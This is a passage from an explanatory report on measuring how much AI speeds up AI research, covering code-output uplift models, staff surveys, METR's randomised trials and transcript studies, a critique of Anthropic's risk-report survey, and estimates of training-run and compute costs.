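Kwa holds β fixed at one half, which was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The uplift estimate depends heavily on this choice. It is exactly 2 at β = 1/3 and 1.7 at β = 1/4. His headline claim therefore requires that Anthropic's contributors used to spend more than a third of their time coding. The company could find out and publish that figure.

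The simple formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between code and other work. To relax this, Kwa uses the same family of formulas that economists apply to compute and research labour. He adds g, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. It can differ from M because people may spend more or less of their day coding once it gets faster. If they divide their time in the most productive way,

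U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M = 8 and β = ½, each value of σ gives one speed-up and one uplift:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding, g | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ. When σ is low, code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Only an enormous speed-up could then produce eight times the code, and it would free most of the day for other work. When σ is high, code can stand in for other work, so researchers spend more time coding as it gets faster, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the increase. The two effects cancel almost exactly when M is near e², about 7.4, which explains Kwa's title.

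However, the cancellation is a coincidence of the mid-2026 values. If code output reached twenty times its old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 for σ = 0.5 and 6.0 for σ = 2. Unless someone measures σ, code counts will become less informative about uplift as they grow.

### Testing the assumptions

At σ = 0, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so non-coding work is a strict bottleneck. If coding then became instantaneous, researchers who had split their time equally between the two could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. In general, M could not exceed 1/(1 − β). Since Anthropic reports M = 8, Kwa considers a strict bottleneck impossible. He also thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would imply that AI speeds up coding more than 23-fold and that contributors now spend less than 17% of their time on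 it.

This holds only if researchers write no more code than their research needs. Someone who believes in the bottleneck can reverse the argument and conclude that uplift is at most 2 and that at most a quarter of the new code contributes to research, while the rest is waste or serves some other purpose. Anthropic's codebase includes its products, and Kwa accepts that if the gains went mostly to people who don't do research, the effect on research would be smaller.

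Kwa takes verbosity seriously. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was longer when they could use AI, by a factor somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83, a rough central value, reduces it to 4.4, and the simple formula then gives an uplift of about 2.1.

Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the following quarter, and then 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that increase, and the newer models do not seem much wordier to him, so most of the later growth must have another cause. He concedes that code could also bloat because researchers no longer have time to read it.

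Low-value code is harder to correct for. METR's staff have used agents to chart the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. To allow for such work, Kwa separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that AI helps much less with high-stakes code, so that an eightfold speed-up on low-stakes code corresponds to only a twofold speed-up on high-stakes code. If low-stakes code took up 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, he estimates uplift at 2.3 to 2.7. Correcting for verbosity as well lowers the estimate to 1.8 to 2.1.

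All of these models assume that researchers divide their time to maximize research output. Kwa calls this "somewhat dubious", since people may write code with agents because they enjoy it. His colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, real code output has grown about 2.5-fold, which implies an uplift of about 1.6. He agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his view too much based on one metric.

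Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. If researchers spend half their time coding, uplift stays above 2 as long as useful code has grown more than fourfold. Padding and low-value work would have to account for at least half of the lines to bring it below 2, which doesn't seem far-fetched if both problems apply. AI probably also helps with some non-coding work, and a 1.3-fold speed-up there would raise the simplest estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

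AI progress may less than double even if uplift is above 2, because research also needs compute. In April 2026, Anthropic described the effect of AI on its overall pace as "well short of" a doubling. Kwa reconciles this with an uplift above 2 by using an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the pace of progress is proportional to uplift raised to the power of 0.55 when compute stays the same. Under this estimate, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up progress about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

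### Surveys of researchers and engineers

A company can also ask its staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, when they had internal access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking about speed and value separately, and published the results in *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*.

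| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 130 employees in research teams | Output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway | About 4x |
| METR, speed | 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers | How much longer their tasks would have taken without AI | 3x |
| METR, value | The same people | Value of their work with AI, compared with no AI (three versions of the question) | 1.4x to 2x |

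Differences between the two groups of respondents may explain part of the gap between 4x and 2x. Anthropic's researchers had access to a stronger model than the public did and had unusually good reasons to learn to use it. METR's sample was 37% academics and doctoral students, and only half of its respondents regularly used Claude Code.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Anthropic tried to exclude new kinds of work by asking about projects people would have done even without AI. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI. On that basis, an engineer in the earlier table whose coding is eight times faster could truthfully report a 4.5-fold speed-up, although the value of the work has risen only 2.8 times.

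A few hours of low-value work can greatly raise an estimate of how much AI speeds up a researcher. METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a forty-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Even if AI helped with nothing else, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it. That is a speed-up of 3.9 times, though the website might be worth very little.

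METR asked respondents about value in three ways, including how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of them, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. The answers agreed moderately well, and METR removed only ten people for inconsistent or impossible answers. This agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because someone who overestimates AI's help will probably do so on every question.

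METR has other reasons to think the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people it contacted by email responded. Its own staff, who know its earlier findings about overestimation, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

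Anthropic expects the true uplift in March to have been somewhat below its poll's median, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Greenblatt explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) that with a true fourfold uplift, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it. He guesses that the actual uplift is far lower than Anthropic expects, at 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, but he has low confidence in this. He bases the guess on using the model and talking to Anthropic employees, so it is hardly firmer evidence than a survey.

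### The randomised trials

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known test of whether people can judge how much AI speeds them up. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. According to *Measuring the impact of early 2025 AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most an hour or two long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

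The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster (Complex Systems, *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*). The tools date from before agents became common, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but people may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. These developers did so by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold or 2.8-fold. That is close to Kwa's simplest estimate, but the agreement may well be luck, since nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size or applies to people with much more practice.

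METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The raw results weakly suggest a speed-up. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). In February 2026, METR (2026) judged these figures unreliable, chiefly because AI had become too useful for people to give up.

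A growing share of developers refused to join METR's trial if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was probably most helpful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably reduced participation further.

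Agents made the timing unreliable. Developers often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours each task took. Developers never finished some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw numbers, but it regards those numbers as very weak evidence of how much larger.

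Kwa cites the refusals as a sign that uplift had become large. They show that developers valued AI and expected it to help, but developers in early 2025 also expected it to help, and it slowed them down. People may dislike working without AI because the work is tedious. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials that give everyone the same task. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but this would make refusals a bigger problem.

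### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR has tried to avoid the problem by studying work that people had already done with AI. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Deng divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

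The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. Deng treats these as soft upper limits on uplift and believes the true figures are substantially lower. The transcripts leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Someone who codes four times faster for half the day and spends the rest in meetings gets a combined speed-up of 2.5. Deng also checked one staff member's tasks in detail and found that almost half of the estimated time without AI was for work that person would not have done without it. Epoch AI likewise treats its estimate of the engineering effort behind code written with OpenAI's Codex as an upper bound, because people without AI would have built less.

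The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones, but Deng had only 34 human estimates to compare. The estimates of time without AI tended to be too high. When several staff members estimated their own daily speed-up, every answer was lower than the calculated one. Deng also compared one person's estimated work with their lines of code. Daily line counts explained about 46% of the variation, so they track work, but loosely, even for one person over a single month.

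The person with the largest time saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Much of the gain may now come from running several agents at once, which a trial that assigns tasks one at a time would not measure. Running several agents may equally lead people to do more work of little value.

### The staff survey in Anthropic's risk report

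Companies have also used staff surveys to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company's automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

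METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey offered little support for the argument. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 respondents could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. Respondents also read in the survey that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and that the capabilities in question were ones "we don't expect to see".

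Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with people who gave reassuring answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that such conversations can push people towards the answer their employer would prefer. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

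METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report, months after release, that the model had automated a key field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and an option for probabilities below 1%. It also objected that Anthropic had asked the wrong question for part of the danger, because AI could dramatically speed up research while people still directed the work, long before it could fully replace a researcher.

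### Repeating the same measurement

A biased measure can still track change if its bias stays the same. If staff always overestimate their uplift by half, a rise in their answers from 2 to 4 means that uplift has doubled. METR wants to survey the same people again for this reason. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, put the current figure at 2, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. All three numbers come from one questionnaire, so the trend they suggest depends on what people remember and expect. Asking again in 2027 would produce a trend from estimates made at the time and also test the forecast.

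Anthropic's self-reports do not yet form a trend of this kind. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users, according to the LessWrong post *wunan's shortform*. For the more capable Opus 4.6, 16 employees gave the same median but a mean of about 2.5x. AI is unlikely to have become less helpful between the two, so the drop in the mean probably reflects who answered. The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview came from a much larger group. Informal Slack polls in October 2026 produced answers of up to 12x, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

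Code counts come closer, because Anthropic has applied one definition every quarter since 2021. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, code per contributor rose from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline. If padding made up the same proportion of the code in both quarters, it would not affect that 3.2-fold increase. With equal weights on code and other work, Kwa's formula converts the increase to a 1.8-fold rise in uplift over half a year, whatever the starting level. This rise is more credible than any estimate of the level, though it would be smaller if the new code was worth less than the old.

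The comparison also requires the rules for accepting code to stay the same, and they are already changing. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. If the company lets that reviewer approve changes by itself, merged lines per engineer could jump within weeks, even if its researchers are learning no faster than before.

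## What a training run costs

A large training run is easier to see from outside a company than its experiments and code are, because the run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. But companies rarely publish what they paid for a run, so most published cost figures are estimates. Analysts work out how much chip time the run took and multiply it by a price per chip-hour.

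### Estimating a run from outside

The compute in a training run is

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Multiplying chips by time gives chip-hours, and then

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

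A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in a common training format, so at 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run therefore needs 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in about 145 days.

The example uses about as much compute as the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI lists that run as the largest known, and estimates that it took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million. That is fewer chip-hours than in the example, which implies that each chip did about 40% more useful work per second.

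Epoch AI calculated the $490 million in two ways. It first multiplied 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour. It then added the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which was between $25 million and $62 million at the assumed prices. The agreement between the two results gives some support to the price per hour but doesn't check the number of chip-hours, because both calculations use the same figure. Epoch AI inferred that figure largely from vague public statements by xAI.

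Cost estimates depend heavily on the assumed utilisation and price. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for the first phase of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those ranges, the run in the example could cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion. The lower utilisation figures are probably too pessimistic for H100s, since Denain and Wu chose them for the H800, a version with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

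Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to convert FLOP to dollars, because the model has to generate long attempts at each task, which uses chips much less efficiently. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this phase at 5% to 20% in their main text and at 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a fifth of a run's FLOP goes to reinforcement learning at a quarter of the usual utilisation, the run needs 1.6 times as many chip-hours as one with the same FLOP at the usual utilisation throughout, and reinforcement learning accounts for half of them.

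### Three ways to count the cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough public study of training costs. It covers 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and uses three methods to estimate costs.

The first method charges a run for the hardware value it uses up, plus energy. A company still owns its chips when a run ends, but they are worth less because better ones have appeared. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, in line with the historical rate of progress in chips. The hardware cost is then approximately

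cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation. A chip that cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would be worth about $29,000 after a year. From then on it would lose about $1.07 for every hour of training. Accountants call this spreading of a purchase over its useful life amortisation.

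The second method multiplies chip-hours by the public price of renting the same chips from a cloud company. It is simpler, but its estimates were about twice as high as the first method's on average. Cottier and colleagues think it overestimates what frontier developers pay, since most own their chips or negotiate private deals.

The third method is meant to cover the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models, because it required a list of contributors. They assumed that development took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, and that a contributor typically spent a fifth of their time on the model. Staff pay, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total, and energy made up 2% to 6%.

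For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the answer depends heavily on what one counts:

| What someone counts for GPT-4 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware value and energy used in the final run | $40 million |
| Hardware value used in the whole development | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

Including staff pay, developing GPT-4 cost well over $100 million. The purchase price of the chips helps in judging who could afford to compete, but counting all of it as a cost of GPT-4 would ignore what else OpenAI could use them for afterwards.

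The multiplier of 1.2 to 4 looks low beside later evidence. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten dollars on research compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs. Some of that research can't be attributed to any single model, so the ratio and the multiplier are not strictly comparable. Still, applying the 2024 ratio to GPT-4 would raise its compute cost from $90 million to about $400 million.

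### How fast the cost has grown

The methods give different costs but similar growth rates. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices and on purchase prices both gave 2.5. For measuring growth, using one method throughout matters more than choosing the best one. The growth rate also depends on which models are included. It rises to about 3 when models trained on Google's own AI chips are left out, as the cost of those chips is uncertain because Google does not sell them.

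Those figures are now history. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, which means that they double every six or seven months. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020 and the 1.49-fold growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 provide a rough check. Together they imply that costs grow by

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times a year

This is close to 3.5, though the two series cover different periods and the check leaves out any change in utilisation.

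The rates of 2.4 and 3.5 describe different groups of models, so they don't show that cost growth has accelerated. The sample used by Cottier and colleagues covers all kinds of AI model and starts four years earlier. With the improvement in chips that they assumed, spending 2.4 times as much each year buys only about 3.3 times as much compute, well short of five.

Chip performance per dollar also improves in jumps. According to Epoch AI, it was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most new spending. Five times as much compute would cost almost five times as much in a flat year, but only two and a half times as much if the price of compute halved. A company's training costs could therefore grow faster or slower because of Nvidia's release schedule, with no change in the company's own research.

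### What the final run leaves out

A cost estimate for a final training run normally excludes earlier small experiments, failed large runs, staff, and the cost of buying or generating data. It may or may not include reinforcement learning. This is especially confusing for models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which probably started from an existing model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base model. An estimate for o3 that includes the base model is therefore several times larger than one that counts only the extra training.

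Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, when it rented nearly all of it:

| Use | Spending in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion |
| All other research and development | about $4.5 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion |

The total for research is based on press reports of $3 billion for training compute and a $1 billion charge for research compute, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Three years would imply $3 billion, and final runs would make up 8% of the total instead of nearly 10%. With no spreading, they would make up 12%. Final runs are a small part of the total in every case. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last three months of the year. They also presumably leave out what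 Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

At a smaller company, a single model can considerably change the share of research compute spending that goes to final training runs. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs. Much of that share came from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Denain and Wu found that the share falls to about 12%, close to OpenAI's, when the Hailuo models are excluded.

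The best-known misreading of a final-run cost concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In its technical report on the V3 model, from December 2024, DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.576 million. This is simply 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s at an assumed rental price of $2. The chip-hours are plausible. When a company publishes the size of its model and its training data, anyone can estimate the compute, because training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

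6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Spread over the reported chip-hours, that comes to about a third of the chips' peak speed, which is a normal level of utilisation.

In early 2025 many people took $5.6 million as the full cost of creating V3 and set it against the billions that American companies were spending. DeepSeek had written that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The result of the comparison depends almost entirely on the other number:

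| DeepSeek's $5.6 million compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | about 900 |
| The final runs of all the models OpenAI released from that spending | about 90 |
| GPT-4's final run, at rental prices (about $80 million) | about 14 |

Only the last row compares one final run with another. A fourteenfold difference is still large, and much of it comes from the falling cost of reaching a given level of performance over the 21 months between the two models.

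If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of research compute as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, its research compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million in total. Buying the 2,048 chips that V3 trained on would cost about $80 million, at $40,000 each. Staff pay would be extra. DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments than a company at the frontier, because it could learn from others which ideas work. This is a guess, since Denain and Wu found such an advantage at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

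### What companies spend on compute in total

A company's total compute bill may be more informative than the cost of one training run, since most research compute goes to other things. The total has also become easier to find, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and the filing contains figures that outsiders previously had to piece together.

| Period | Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure |
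|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion |

The first and last figures come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* and are in line with fourfold growth a year. The 2025 figure, a threefold rise on 2024, comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Epoch AI had earlier used press reports to estimate Anthropic's research and inference compute for 2025 at $6.8 billion in total, which was within about 7% of the figure in the filings.

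Anthropic spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous two quarters combined, but its compute probably did not grow as much. The company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When customers wanted more than it had, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. This part of the increase came from product demand, and some of it went to higher prices for the same chips.

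The division of compute between research and customers can also change quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. That is almost a fivefold increase, while the total compute bill grew 3.8-fold. Paying customers' share of compute fell from 44% to 27%. The research figure includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, so an increase can mean bigger training runs, more experiments or more employees running agents, and the filing does not separate these.

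### The billion-dollar forecast

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4 at $40 million in March 2023 and assumed growth of 2.4 times a year:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Public estimates had not reached that figure by July 2026. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database at each date, adjusted for inflation. In July 2026 the highest cost was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year since GPT-4, it would have been about 18 times, or $740 million. The highest public estimate is even further below what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted. Cottier and colleagues cite him as saying in April 2024 that a single run would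 cost close to $1 billion that year, and up to $10 billion within the following two years.

The forecast may have come true, though no one outside the companies can confirm it. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on research compute. If the shares that Denain and Wu found apply, $1.1 billion to $2.7 billion of that would go to final runs. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026 is for research, and a tenth of that half is for final runs, OpenAI's final runs would cost $2.5 billion. Both estimates cover all the models a company releases in a year, and the share for final runs may have fallen as staff use more agents. But a single run at twice the cost of Grok 4 would cost nearly a billion dollars, which either company could easily afford.

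Secrecy makes it hard to do better than this. For many of the older models, Cottier and colleagues could take the number of chips and the length of the run from the developer's own publication. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI had to infer the size of the cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Its estimates were:

| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low | High |
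|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Resulting cost | $130 million | $1.2 billion |

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the true range is narrower than the last row. Even so, GPT-4.5 alone might have met the forecast, at rental prices, almost two years early. Epoch AI knew even less about Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video model, and its low and high compute estimates differ by a factor of 100. Errors this large can obscure a year's growth of 3.5 times. The long-run trend is more reliable than any single point because it averages over many models, but only as long as the sample keeps gaining new models with decent estimates.

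### What a rising cost can mean

The cost of a training run is an input, so it would measure progress only if the same spending always bought the same improvement, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

A company may spend more because it expects AI to become very valuable. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so a large bill in 2026 reflects what its managers believed in 2025, and they may have been wrong. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*, Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He expects AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners within a few years, but he is much less sure how soon it will bring in money. A cautious company might therefore spend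 less than its own view of research progress would justify.

Competition can push spending up. If every company doubles its training budget to avoid falling behind, their relative positions stay the same. Some progress will probably follow, since larger runs have usually produced better models, but the size of the increase is weak evidence of how promising the research looks.

Diminishing returns would also raise costs. Model performance tends to improve by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, so even steady progress requires exponentially larger runs. At present, the cost of a run rises 3.5-fold for each year's gain in capability. If the same gain began to require a tenfold increase and companies paid for it, training costs would grow much faster but capability would not. Faster growth in costs is therefore not enough to show that AI research has accelerated.

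Costs can also fall while models improve. GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 but, according to Epoch AI, used less training compute. OpenAI had multiplied training compute by around 100 with each earlier whole-number generation. Its supply of chips kept growing, so it had more compute relative to the size of its runs, and Epoch AI expected it to return to larger ones.

### Run length and chip supply

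Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This cannot continue for long, because a company that starts a very long run commits itself to chips and methods that will be out of date before the run ends.

Suppose a company wants a model ready by a certain date and can start training L years before it. A longer run gets more chip time, but an earlier start means worse chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to

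L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, though the 90% interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, compute growth will slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Companies could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

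Faster research can make training runs cheaper, so cost can be a misleading sign of research speed. Under the formula, if algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the best length for a training run would fall to 5.7 months, and the run would cost a third less on the same number of chips.

Chip supply is a firmer limit on the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a much faster rise in 2023. If that pace holds and the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of new computing power would double each year. A share of 1% would reach 64% in six years.

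Most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, as Epoch AI points out, so frontier developers can for a while increase their own compute faster than the total supply grows by taking a larger share of it. After that, they would need chip production to accelerate, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A data centre with a gigawatt of power also takes about two years to build.

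Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Since then Anthropic has disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly seven times its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Only about $70 billion of that falls due within a year, and the rest depends on revenue Anthropic has yet to earn.

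If training compute eventually grew only as fast as the supply of new chips, by a factor of 2.5 a year, and chips kept improving at the present rate, the cost of a frontier run would rise by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 3.5. Progress would slow by less than that if researchers found better ways to use their compute.

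## What it costs to train to a fixed standard

The cost of training a model to a fixed score is a better measure of research progress than the cost of the largest run, because it falls when researchers find ways to reach the score with less compute. It also falls when chips get cheaper, so analysts have to correct for that.

### Separating better methods from cheaper chips

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training run needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method needs a third as much compute as the old one, efficiency has tripled. The cost of reaching the standard is then

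cost = compute needed × price of compute

Suppose a training run costs $100 million. Over the next year, better methods reach the same score with a third of the compute, and chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar. Together they reduce the cost by a factor of 3 × 1.49 = 4.47, to about $22 million. Methods alone would have saved $67 million and chips alone $33 million, which adds up to more than the $78 million actually saved. Because the two factors multiply, analysts divide the credit using logarithms. Methods get ln 3 / ln 4.47, or 73%, and chips get 27%.

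GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, provides a real case. The researcher Andrej Karpathy puts its original training cost at about $43,000, and by early 2026 he could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how this 600-fold fall might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
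| Cheaper chips | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training data | 8 | 33% |

Only the factor for chips comes from a published trend. Byrnes, who stresses that he has never trained a language model, chose the others to be plausible and to multiply to 600.

Even the factor for chips is uncertain. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) examined an earlier reproduction of GPT-2, which Karpathy trained in 2024 for $672. He attributes a roughly tenfold saving over five years to better chips, more than Byrnes attributes to them over seven. But he assumes that Nvidia's H100 performs almost 2 × 10^15 operations a second, about twice its speed in a common training format. At the lower speed, chips would explain a factor of about 5.5, and the factor left for methods and software would double.

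### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, training data and scores at predicting text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow, and assumed that progress makes every parameter and every token count for more each year:

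error = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. A, B, α and β are constants, while g and h are the yearly rates at which models get better at using parameters and data. A statistical fit finds the values that best match the 231 results. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

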